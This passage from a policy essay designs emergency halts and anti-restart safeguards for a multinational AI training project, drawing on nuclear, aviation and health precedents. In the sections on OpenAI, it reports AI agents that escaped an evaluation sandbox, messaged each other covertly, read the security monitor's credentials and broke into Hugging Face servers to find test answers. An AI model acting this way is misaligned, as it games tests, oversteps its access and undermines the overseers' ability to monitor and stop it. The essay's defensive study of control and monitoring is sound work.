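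This could change if the networks grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. No one could contact the owners of that many machines one by one, as BNB Chain did with its validators. Kryś and colleagues write that developers in the field know about the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

Stopping the coordinator also leaves the model in circulation. Contributors often hold full copies during training, and these projects generally publish the weights anyway, so anyone with enough chips can continue training it. A network can also start with a strong open-weight model and improve it with further training, which needs less communication between machines and so suits distant contributors better. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion weights. Later tests suggested that it was slightly worse than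 the model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the decentralised training was the cause.

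## Decide fast enough in an emergency

Blockchain operators who agreed on what was wrong stopped their networks within minutes or hours. In a joint training run, governments would have to agree, and they might learn of the danger late. Stopping the run requires detecting the problem, notifying the custodians, assessing the evidence, deciding to halt, carrying out the halt and verifying that every site has stopped.

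### Where OpenAI lost time

The best-documented AI emergency so far happened inside one company. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) could exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to look for the test's answers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to agents passing each other messages through a shared service, and decided that the evaluation could continue. An internal team had noticed the same behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after another alert on 19 July, when the breach was already over.

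Finishing the halt took longer still. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had blocked the evaluation by 20 July. On 23 July, staff reported that everything using the research model family involved was shut down. The company stopped all training of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

OpenAI owned the machines and needed nobody's vote, yet 23 days passed between the June alert and the end of the evaluation, and another nine before the last known checkpoint was off. A faster vote would not have helped, because most of the delay came from a wrong assessment and much of the rest from incomplete confirmation.

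OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

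### How fast governments have decided

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is probably the closest precedent for a multinational decision. On 10 March 2019, a MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model about 19 hours later, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The American regulator, the FAA, said that same day that it saw no basis for a grounding. It ordered one on 13 March, three and a half days after the Ethiopian crash, when new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two accidents were alike.

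An alarming result in a training run would pose a similar problem, with ambiguous technical evidence, a lot of money at stake and many governments looking at the same data. The regulator that had certified the aircraft, in the country that built it, was among the last to ground it. But each regulator could remove the danger from its own airspace alone, which a host state could not do by withdrawing its site from a training run. Each grounding also put more pressure on the remaining regulators to act.

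The closing of American airspace on 11 September 2001 was much faster. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered all aircraft to land about 40 minutes after the second plane hit the World Trade Center. Some 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers had cleared the sky about two and a half hours later. This is a good model for carrying out a stop, since the person running the system could order one that was safe and reversible, but the attacks were on live television, so it is a poor model for assessing an emergency. It also involved only one government.

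The World Health Organization's emergency declarations show how much the speed of a decision can vary when the evidence is unclear and an alarm is expensive. The director-general decides after hearing from a committee of experts. In 2009, the director-general declared an emergency over swine flu on the day the committee first met. In 2014, the Ebola declaration came four and a half months after the WHO first reported the outbreak. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, its committee split on 22 and 23 January, and the declaration followed on 30 January. In 2022, most of the committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, but the director-general declared one two days later. An AI project could also let one official decide after hearing from a panel, so that a divided panel doesn't prevent a decision.

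Ambassadors can meet quickly, but any of them with a veto can still block a decision. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began in 1990. It also voted within about a day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia vetoed the draft resolution. In NATO, three allies were already blocking plans to defend Turkey when it requested consultations on 10 February 2003, before the Iraq war, and the dispute took another six days to settle.

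Two other NATO cases are relevant to how a project should use the first day. On 12 September 2001, the allies agreed that the previous day's attacks would count as an attack on them all if they had come from abroad, and they confirmed this on 2 October after seeing the evidence. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in Poland, and early reports blamed Russia. By the time ambassadors met the next morning, the evidence pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Retaliating that evening would have been dangerous. A pause in training is much easier to reverse than retaliation, so a project can act on weaker evidence.

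### A time budget for nine countries

Suppose Forethought's nine founders share a run, and six must agree for it to continue. Under a vote-first rule, training goes on while the governments consider an alert. Under an automatic rule, a top-severity alert stops every site unless duty officers establish within 30 minutes that it is false. After a stop, training resumes only if six governments agree.

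| Step | Vote first, good case | Vote first, bad case | Automatic halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Notification | 1 hour | 9.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Assessment | 24 hours | 84 hours | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 12 hours | 6 days | None |
| Execution | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Training stops after** | **38 hours** | **10 days** | **1 hour 25 minutes** |
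| Confirmation | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| **Halt confirmed after** | **50 hours** | **10.4 days** | **13 hours 25 minutes** |

The detection figure is based on OpenAI's new target for notifying staff, on the assumption that the monitors flag the behaviour as soon as it starts. The notification figures come from CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the President. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year, and that the State Department holds exercises in which messages should arrive in under ten minutes.

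The good case allows about a day for assessment, which is how long OpenAI needed in July to connect an alert with the break-in. The bad case allows the three and a half days that the FAA took. For the decision, the good case uses NATO's overnight response in 2022, and the bad case uses its six-day dispute in 2003. The bad case probably counts some time twice, because the FAA's figure includes its decision. The 15 minutes for execution is a guess at how long the sites would need to receive the command, save their state and acknowledge. The confirmation time assumes that inspectors can reach every site within 12 hours.

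If chip licences last two days, a site that ignores the command can delay the shutdown by up to two days under either rule. Time zones could also slow the vote. When it is 9 a.m. in Washington in December, it is 11 p.m. in Tokyo and 3 a.m. the next day in Wellington.

OpenAI's estimate of "more than a day" of warning allows a rough test of the two rules. With that much warning, the automatic halt would have come well before the break-in, but a vote would have been in time only with at least 38 hours' warning. Neither rule helps if duty officers dismiss the alert, as they did in June. The project should therefore spend at least as much effort on the people and instruments used to judge alerts as on its voting procedure.

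### Days, months or years

A delay matters more the faster the danger grows. The worst case in this debate is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, until they far surpass humans. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that this might happen too fast for a rival state to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, take "too fast" to mean days to weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years.

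The two sides disagree more about the numbers than about what to do. Abecassis wants governments to act on earlier and more visible signs, such as the concentration of computing power, because waiting for automated research leaves almost no margin. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that if automated research proves too late a signal, states could agree on earlier ones with wider safety margins. A joint project can likewise set the conditions that trigger a halt earlier and with wider margins.

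Forecasts published in 2026 mostly suggest that a decision process lasting months would be fast enough, but only narrowly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

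By November, their group had seen evidence of faster progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If both happen in the same year, they will be at most months apart. One simple model they cite reaches superintelligence in about a year, if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion.

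Others are less sure that an intelligence explosion will come so soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. These forecasts mainly concern when an explosion would start or finish, and a late one could still be fast.

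A designer can estimate how much research would happen during a delay without settling the dispute. If AI makes research *a* times as fast as it used to be, a delay of *d* days allows as much research as *a* × *d* days did at the old pace. METR's estimate corresponds to *a* = 2. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month, which would make *a* about 10 or 120.

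| Time before training stops | Research at 2 times the old pace | At 10 times | At 120 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 25 minutes | 3 hours | 14 hours | 7 days |
| 38 hours | 3 days | 16 days | 6 months |
| 10 days | 20 days | 100 days | over 3 years |

At today's pace, even ten days is tolerable for this danger. At ten times that pace, a vote is probably acceptable if it goes well but not if it goes badly. At 120 times, only the automatic halt still looks adequate. Even that would fail if AI became radically superhuman within hours or minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody has thoroughly ruled out. The only protection against that is to stop before the dangerous stage of training begins.

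The calculation also assumes that a halt stops the research. The AI systems doing the research are already trained, so they would keep running under a halt that covers training but permits inference. The halt rule has to cover their inference as well.

### Halt first, vote afterwards

The simplest remedy is to authorize a duty officer in advance to halt the run without calling a minister. Governments would still decide whether training resumes. With custodians in New Zealand, Germany and the United States, three officers on eight-hour shifts could cover the whole day without anyone working nights. Each officer would need authority over all the sites, which some governments will dislike. They may accept it more easily if the officers can only stop the run, not start it.

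The officers also need a direct line to governments outside the project, which might otherwise misread a sudden halt or learn of an escaped model from the news. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for a line to China for AI incidents before the two presidents met in September 2026, but that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

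An automatic trigger works even when the duty officer is asleep, mistaken or under pressure, but someone has to define it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises three November 2026 proposals in California and the US Congress for allowing emergency shutdowns without specifying what evidence would justify one. None of the proposals is law yet. A joint project could start with events that instruments can record, such as a model getting past a security boundary, contacting an outside server without permission or reaching a set score on a test of dangerous abilities.

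Triggers of this kind suit sudden events, but Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, without a single identifiable moment when it happens. Abecassis worries about progress in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Scheduled checks would partly address this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies' safety policies have called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. The custodians could vote at the same points on whether to continue.

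The monitoring system can fail too, or a model can interfere with it. Axios reports that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents were able to read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Each site should therefore stop training if it doesn't receive a regular signal from the monitors, so that disabling them also stops the run. At least one monitor should run on equipment that the training cluster can't reach.

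A halt should expire if one duty officer or engineer ordered it on a suspicion, without a top-severity alert, and two custodians don't confirm it in time. The limit could be 72 hours, almost twice the 37 hours that notification, assessment and voting take when all goes well. With a 24-hour limit, the run would often restart before the governments had decided. An automatic halt after a severe alert should not expire, because if it did, an attacker or the model itself could restart training by keeping the custodians from meeting.

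### The cost of false alarms

Under the automatic rule, a false alarm that the duty officers can't dismiss leaves the chips idle for about 37 hours, or 1.7% of a 90-day run, while the governments assess the evidence and vote. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models after the July incident, with its largest planned run of that kind still on hold. Nine such false alarms would idle a joint run for about two weeks in total.

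The number of automatic halts depends on how severe the members decide an alert must be to trigger one. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier monitoring system checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce almost 600 moderate alerts. If each led to a separate 37-hour halt, the halts would total two and a half years. So only alerts at the highest level can trigger an automatic halt, and staff have to review the rest while training continues.

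A project can't infer from the zero that real danger is rare, because the system watched coding agents. OpenAI says its monitoring of this kind had concentrated on them rather than on research workloads, where the trouble started a few weeks later. A project should measure the rate of real danger on its own sites with small trial runs, as it would for the power sensors.

Good monitoring may take up more of a run's computing time than the halts it causes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports one company's figure. If a joint run had to set aside the same share of its computing power, it would lose the equivalent of 18 days out of 90, as much as it would lose to 11 or 12 false alarms.

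The members can lose less time to false alarms by letting duty officers end the obvious ones. If six of the nine countries' officers agreed within four hours that a faulty sensor was to blame, training could resume without a full vote, and the alarm would take up 0.2% of the run. Because this gives the officers some of the power to continue training, they should need the same six-of-nine agreement as their governments and should have to record their reasons. Without these safeguards, a tired night shift could repeat the mistake of 27 June on behalf of nine countries.

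## Prevent one member from restarting a halted run

After a halt, every host still has most of what it had before. To restart the run alone, a member needs enough chips, the training code and data, people who know how the run works, and a complete checkpoint unless it is willing to start from the beginning. The other members can take away some of these things but not all, so it helps to know first how long losing each one would delay a restart.

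### How long a restart would take

Forethought's plan puts half the computing power in the United States. Suppose the project halts a 90-day run at 80%, and the American government decides to finish it alone. The time it needs is

T = (1 − c) · D / (s · e)

where c is the share of the training already in its checkpoint, D is the length of the run on all the chips, s is the member's share of the chips, and e is the efficiency of its methods compared with the original ones. With the latest checkpoint and the same methods, it needs 0.2 × 90 / 0.5 = 36 days. Without a checkpoint, it needs 180.

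| Starting point | Half the chips | A third | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 80% | 36 days | 54 days | 180 days |
| Older checkpoint, at 50% | 90 days | 135 days | 450 days |
| From scratch | 180 days | 270 days | 900 days |
| From scratch, with methods twice as efficient | 90 days | 135 days | 450 days |

Losing every checkpoint sets the United States back 144 days in this example. The delay would be 36 days if the halt came 20% of the way through the run, and 171 days if it came at 95%, when finishing from the checkpoint would take nine more days.

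The last row matters more the longer a halt lasts. Engineers who repeat a run already know which settings worked, and they can use any better methods published since. Scher and Thiergart consider algorithmic progress a core difficulty in verifying any agreement on AI development.

The other members can use the 36 days to respond. If they take ten days to decide what to do, as in the bad case for an emergency vote, they have 26 left. This assumes they notice the restart on the first day, which power meters should make possible at a declared site.

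If the members halted the run because the model could already do something dangerous, a host with a readable checkpoint can use that model the same day without finishing the run, and on far fewer chips than training takes. The members should therefore lock the checkpoint first.

### Locking the checkpoint

A full checkpoint is small enough to carry on one large solid-state drive. A model with two trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The training software also keeps running averages for each weight, which bring the full checkpoint to perhaps 28 terabytes. A thief could leave the averages behind, because the software can rebuild them in a short stretch of training.

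The members can encrypt the checkpoint with public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts and a different one decrypts. Every site would have the encrypting key, so it could encrypt its checkpoint within minutes of a stop order without asking anyone. The nine custodians would hold shares of the decrypting key, and six of them would have to cooperate to decrypt the checkpoint.

Since the locked file is useless by itself, every member can keep a copy, so no single fire or hostile government can destroy the project's work. If the halt may last for years, the members should also put these copies in jointly sealed storage, in case someone eventually breaks the encryption.

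The project can lock its routine checkpoints too. In Google's version of DiLoCo, a group of chips that fails can catch up using the groups still running, so the project would seldom need a checkpoint. It could encrypt every checkpoint under the divided key from the first day and ask the custodians to unlock one only if every group failed at once.

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect the model during training. Training requires arithmetic on the weights, and ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights produces nonsense. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for frontier training, so each site has to decrypt the weights into its machines' memory. If the members split the run by data parallelism, every host has a readable copy of the whole model on site until the halt and can save it at any time.

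Some chips offer partial protection by decrypting data only inside a secure area, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing ones may not withstand a well-resourced state. Dividing the model's layers among the countries protects the model better, because a host that copies its own machines' memory gets only its own layers, but it makes training less efficient. Without that division, locking the checkpoint stops a host that decides to restart after the halt, but not one that planned ahead and had already copied the model.

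### Proving that no copy survives

To end a run permanently, four of the nine custodians can destroy their key shares, which leaves the locked checkpoint unreadable if there are no backups. Inspectors can also shred individual drives, or fill a drive with random data and read all of it back to show that no room remains for an old file.

Undeclared copies are much harder to rule out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had a similar problem in Iran. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2006) reports that after three years of intensive work, the agency had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared but could not conclude that there was no undeclared material. Undeclared copies of a file may be even harder to detect, because copying can leave no trace on the original. Uranium does leave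 traces, and inspectors had found enriched particles at places where Iran had made, used or stored parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Inspectors looking for a hidden checkpoint would have to rely on the site's network records and its staff. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, but the host country can obstruct them. In January 2006, Iran refused to let the IAEA interview the former head of an Iranian physics research centre, then made him available a month later. A treaty should give inspectors the right to interview any engineer promptly, preferably outside the host country.

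The members can't be certain that a host has deleted everything. They should ask for deletion anyway, because it removes the easy copies and gives a whistleblower a clear violation to report. But they should plan their response assuming a restart would take 36 days, not 180.

### Chips, code and know-how

Chip licences limit what a host can do with a hidden checkpoint. If the licences have a week left when the halt begins, the host can complete about 4% of the run using half the chips before the licences expire. Without licences, the members have to rely on physical measures. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. For a long halt, the members could move the chips or essential networking equipment to another country, but the new host could then misuse whatever it received.

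Members that want to keep running finished models on the chips could limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing the chips into groups, of 128 for example, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. A host could replace the cables, but inspectors would probably see the work on camera.

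The code and data are hardly worth locking. Every site needs the code to take part in the run, and much of the data probably comes from the public web, where a government could collect it again.

The members could spread the staff over several countries so that no host has experts on every part of the system. This would slow an attempt to restart, but it would also make ordinary faults harder to fix. The protection would weaken over time as the engineers learned one another's work. A host can also hire people or compel its own citizens to help, and the other members cannot take back what those people know.

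Iran's nuclear programme shows how durable this kind of knowledge is. By 2006, IAEA inspectors had concluded that Iran had run experiments to learn almost every step in making nuclear fuel. The 2015 deal limited Iran's equipment and stockpile of enriched uranium but could not remove that experience. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 1 July 2019 Iran exceeded the stockpile limit. By November 2020, the stockpile was about 12 times the limit, according to The Iran Primer's *Biden & Iran*.

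Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* quotes an American general's estimate that the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb had fallen from a year under the deal to "10 to 15 days" in 2023. A joint AI project could likewise set a minimum restart time and tighten its controls whenever new chips or better methods brought the estimated time below that minimum.

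### What seals did in North Korea and Iran

North Korea shut down its nuclear reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 in exchange for American aid, and the IAEA sealed the site's main facilities and kept inspectors there. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how this ended. On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency wanted time to work out which seals and cameras had to stay. On 21 December, its inspectors reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor. Over the next three days, North Korea broke the seals on more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, the fuel factory and the plant that extracts plutonium. It then ordered the inspectors out, and the last two were due to leave on 31 December.

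The seals and cameras worked as well as their designers could reasonably expect. Inspectors saw the tampering as it happened, and IAEA staff recovered the recordings from all 15 cameras. After the inspectors left, outsiders knew much less. On 26 February 2003, the American secretary of state praised North Korea for keeping the reactor idle, but his department confirmed a day later that it was running, as PBS (2003) reported.

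The fate of the fuel rods was even less clear. In March, an American official estimated that North Korea would need about six months to extract their plutonium, enough for four to six weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. In April, four months after breaking the seals, North Korea told American diplomats that it had already finished (Arms Control Association's *Chronology*), but the inspectors who could have checked this were gone.

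The inspectors returned in July 2007 under another agreement, and North Korea destroyed the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and announced on 25 April that it was extracting plutonium (Fox News' *Timeline of North Korea's Nuclear, Missile Programs*). Four years later, it announced that it would restart the reactor too. IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) describes satellite images of new trenches, apparently for a cooling system that didn't need the tower. On 31 August 2013, a satellite photographed steam rising beside the reactor (38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor*, 2013).

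Iran gave notice and let inspectors watch when it restarted its nuclear work. On 1 August 2005, it told the IAEA that it would resume converting uranium at Isfahan after a nine-month suspension. It began a week later, on the day the IAEA installed its cameras and before their usual 24-hour test was complete, according to the IAEA's *Iran Begins Feeding Uranium into Uranium Conversion Facility* (2005). It removed the remaining seals two days after that. In January 2006, it removed the seals on its enrichment equipment, again in front of inspectors, and by 11 February it was feeding uranium into a centrifuge.

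| Activity | First notice | Restart | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor | 12 December 2002 | Confirmed 27 February 2003 | 11 weeks |
| Isfahan conversion plant | 1 August 2005 | 8 August 2005 | 1 week |
| Natanz enrichment plant | 3 January 2006 | 11 February 2006 | 39 days |
| Yongbyon plutonium extraction | 14 April 2009 | Announced 25 April 2009 | 11 days |
| Yongbyon reactor, without its cooling tower | 2 April 2013 | Steam seen 31 August 2013 | 5 months |

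The seals did not prevent the restart in any of these cases. They made it hard to restart secretly, and other governments then had between a week and five months to respond, but those governments never stopped a restart in that time. According to the IAEA's chronology, the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006. That was almost four years after North Korea cut the seals and five days after it tested a nuclear weapon.

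The intervals also depended on the condition of the equipment. Isfahan was ready to run and needed a week. The Yongbyon reactor took about twice as long to restart without its cooling tower as with it, although it had also already been idle for years. A data centre that the members have only switched off is more like Isfahan. Removing parts that are hard to replace would add some delay, but a determined host might manage without them, as North Korea seems to have done.

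Ansari argues that controls built into AI hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, revealing tampering without having to make it impossible. This standard is sensible for equipment in a host's own building, but the members then need to agree before the run on what they will do if a seal breaks. If they start negotiating only after it breaks, they may use up most of the 36 days.

A broken seal also leaves a lasting gap in what inspectors know. The IAEA calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", and inspectors then have to measure the nuclear material again before they can vouch for it. Checking a checkpoint again wouldn't show whether someone had copied it, because the original looks the same afterward. After even a few unmonitored hours, the members should assume that the host has a copy.

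Inspectors can also lose track of a nuclear program during a war. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that, as of November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the agency also had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

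### Who may lift a halt

A treaty needs a legal way to restart, because many halts will turn out to be unnecessary and because a member that cannot expect to resume has more reason to cheat. It should also rule out the legal arguments that North Korea and Iran used. North Korea told the IAEA that the freeze came from its deal with the United States and did not concern the agency. Iran called its suspension voluntary and non-binding, and in January 2006 gave six days' notice that it was ending part of it. The treaty should make a halt binding until the custodians lift it, even if a member leaves or declares the agreement void.

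The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea announced it was leaving in January 2003, requires members to give 90 days' notice before they withdraw. In a joint AI project, a member with half the chips and a checkpoint could finish the run in well under 45 days. A notice period therefore helps only if the seals stay in place and the site's chips stay off until the period ends. The other members could use that time to remove equipment the project owns.

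Resuming a halted run should require votes from six of the nine custodians, the same as continuing one, because otherwise an ordinary majority could undo a halt at once. However, this lets four custodians keep a safe run halted for as long as they like.

Before they vote, the custodians need to know what caused the alarm, which requires running the halted model. They could unlock one copy for a test site with 1% of the project's chips. Finishing the last 20% of the run there would take about five years, so the risk is that the host copies the model rather than completing the training on site. The best place for the tests is therefore a member country with few chips of its own, which could do the least with a stolen copy.

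The engineers should reproduce the problem in the halted model and then show that their fix removes it. A team that had no part in building the model should repeat the tests, and the custodians who voted for the halt should choose at least one member of that team. The inspectors should confirm that nobody trained the model during the halt. They can compare the power records from every site with the halt order, and check the stored checkpoint against a digital fingerprint taken on the day of the halt. A match shows that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't rule out other copies.

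The custodians also have to choose which checkpoint to restart from. If the dangerous behaviour first appeared at 75%, it may be safer to go back to 70% and train from there with the fix in place, so the project should keep several older checkpoints under the same lock. For a run halted at 80%, going back to 70% means repeating nine days of work on all the chips.

At Isfahan, Iran began feeding uranium before the inspectors had finished testing their cameras. To avoid a similar gap in monitoring, the custodians should issue chip licences and unlock the checkpoint only after inspectors have installed and tested the monitoring equipment at every site. The first licences could cover two days of training, about 2% of the run. The engineers would then repeat the test that had raised the alarm, and the custodians would issue more licences only if the model passed.

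## Keep a veto from becoming a means of extortion

If four custodians can keep a safe run halted, they can also ask for something in return for their votes, such as money or a concession unrelated to AI. Economists call this hold-up: a partner waits until the others have sunk money into a project, then threatens to block it to get better terms.

### Why the price rises once the money is spent

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) traces hold-up to investments that are worth much more in one use than in any other. Suppose the members have spent $60 billion on a run that is now half finished. If they complete it, it will be worth $90 billion after the remaining costs, but if they give up, they can only rent out the chips for $10 billion. Economists call the $80 billion difference a quasi-rent, and it exists only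 while the members keep cooperating. A custodian with a veto can demand almost all of it, and the others will still do better by paying than by giving up.

Before the treaty, they could have chosen another country. Oliver Williamson, another founder of this theory, called this change a "fundamental transformation", in which a buyer with many possible suppliers before signing may depend on a single one afterwards.

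A detailed contract helps only in part, because nobody can foresee every dispute. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) therefore treats ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A joint training run's treaty can't fully define "unsafe", so the right to judge an ambiguous test result is valuable.

Companies often solve the problem by merging, but in a multinational run one country would then own everything. Klein and colleagues also mention joint ownership as a solution, but it doesn't help if every owner can block the others.

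In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) explains why many Moscow shops stood empty while the kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Too many parties held rights to each shop, and each could keep the others from using it. Heller calls this an anticommons, the opposite of a commons, which people overuse because nobody can keep anyone out. Heller warns that gathering such rights back into one usable bundle can be "brutal and slow".

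An anticommons can hurt even the people who demand payment. Suppose finishing the run is worth between $0 and $160 billion to the operator, and the custodians consider every value in that range equally likely. A single custodian with a veto does best by asking for $80 billion, which the operator pays half the time. If nine custodians each set a price separately, each does best by asking for $16 billion. The total is then $144 billion, which the operator pays only one time in ten. On average, the nine together collect $14.4 billion, compared with $40 billion for the single custodian.

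### What nine vetoes would cost

Suppose everyone knows that $80 billion is at stake and that all nine custodians must agree to continue. The operator, acting for the investors, has to bargain with nine parties that can each block the deal. If all ten are equally good at bargaining, a reasonable guess is that each gets a tenth, so the operator keeps $8 billion and the custodians take $72 billion. With the $10 billion it could have had from the chips anyway, the operator recovers $18 billion of the $60 billion it spent, so it would not start the run if it foresaw this outcome.

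The custodians are also investors, which restrains some of them. In Forethought's plan, the United States owns 52% of the project and would lose heavily if it failed. An ally with a 1.875% stake would lose $1.5 billion if this run collapsed but could gain $8 billion by threatening to block it.

If any six of the nine custodians can continue the run, the operator can ignore one that refuses and work with the others. But a custodian that also hosts a site can still withdraw its chips. The table assumes that the run has 45 days left and that each day of delay costs $0.4 billion. In the first row, all ten parties split the avoided loss equally. In the other rows, the operator splits it equally with whoever is holding out.

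| Who holds out | Threatened loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine, when all nine must agree | $80 billion | $8 billion each |
| One host with a ninth of the chips, when six suffice | $2.3 billion (5.6 days' delay) | $1.1 billion |
| Four custodians together, when six suffice | $80 billion | $10 billion each |
| One host with half the chips, when six suffice | $18 billion (45 days' delay) | $9 billion |

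Four custodians who act together do better than nine who bargain separately, but such a group is fragile because the operator needs only one of them to change sides. It could offer that one $11 billion and still save $29 billion. Acting together would probably work only for close allies. The case in the last row, which fits the United States in Forethought's plan, is more worrying because the voting rule does little about it.

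These figures conflict with the safety argument for letting one or two custodians stop the run. If one custodian can stop the run indefinitely, every custodian has the veto in the first row. If stopping it takes two, any pair could together ask for $40 billion, and a pair is much easier to assemble than a group of four.

Allowing safety halts and preventing extortion conflict less than they appear to, because a safety halt mainly needs to start quickly, while extortion works only if the halt lasts. If a custodian acting alone can halt the run for only three days, it can threaten a loss of $1.2 billion instead of $80 billion.

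### Iran's billion dollars in Eurodif

Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in France, shows what can happen to a partner that pays for a project but has no control over it. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran's shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output, and Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. Iran also owned 40% of a company that held 25% of Eurodif, according to a 1977 report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

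After its 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and demanded its loan back. France replied that Iran owed it money for the cancelled orders. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), a report of one of the lawsuits, describes how companies tried to seize the loan repayments as compensation. By the time Iran's parliament approved arbitration in May 1987, France had agreed to repay $330 million (MEES's *Financial and Banking News*, 1987).

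The two sides did not settle until the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so in real terms this was around 60% of what Iran had lent. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and delivered nothing. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that the shares gave it no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium.

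Iran could do little to obstruct the plant, because French law alone governed it and Eurodif found other customers. France could wait because it had both the plant and the money. A project that abolished every veto to prevent extortion would put its smaller members in Iran's position.

### Vetoes in the European Union

The European Union has the opposite problem, since many of its foreign policy and budget decisions need the consent of all 27 members. Heinz (2026) cites the political scientist Michal Ovádek's count of 48 vetoes since 2011, 21 of them by Hungary. Ovádek (2025) considers these only a small part of the veto's effect, because a threat is often enough to make the other governments give way.

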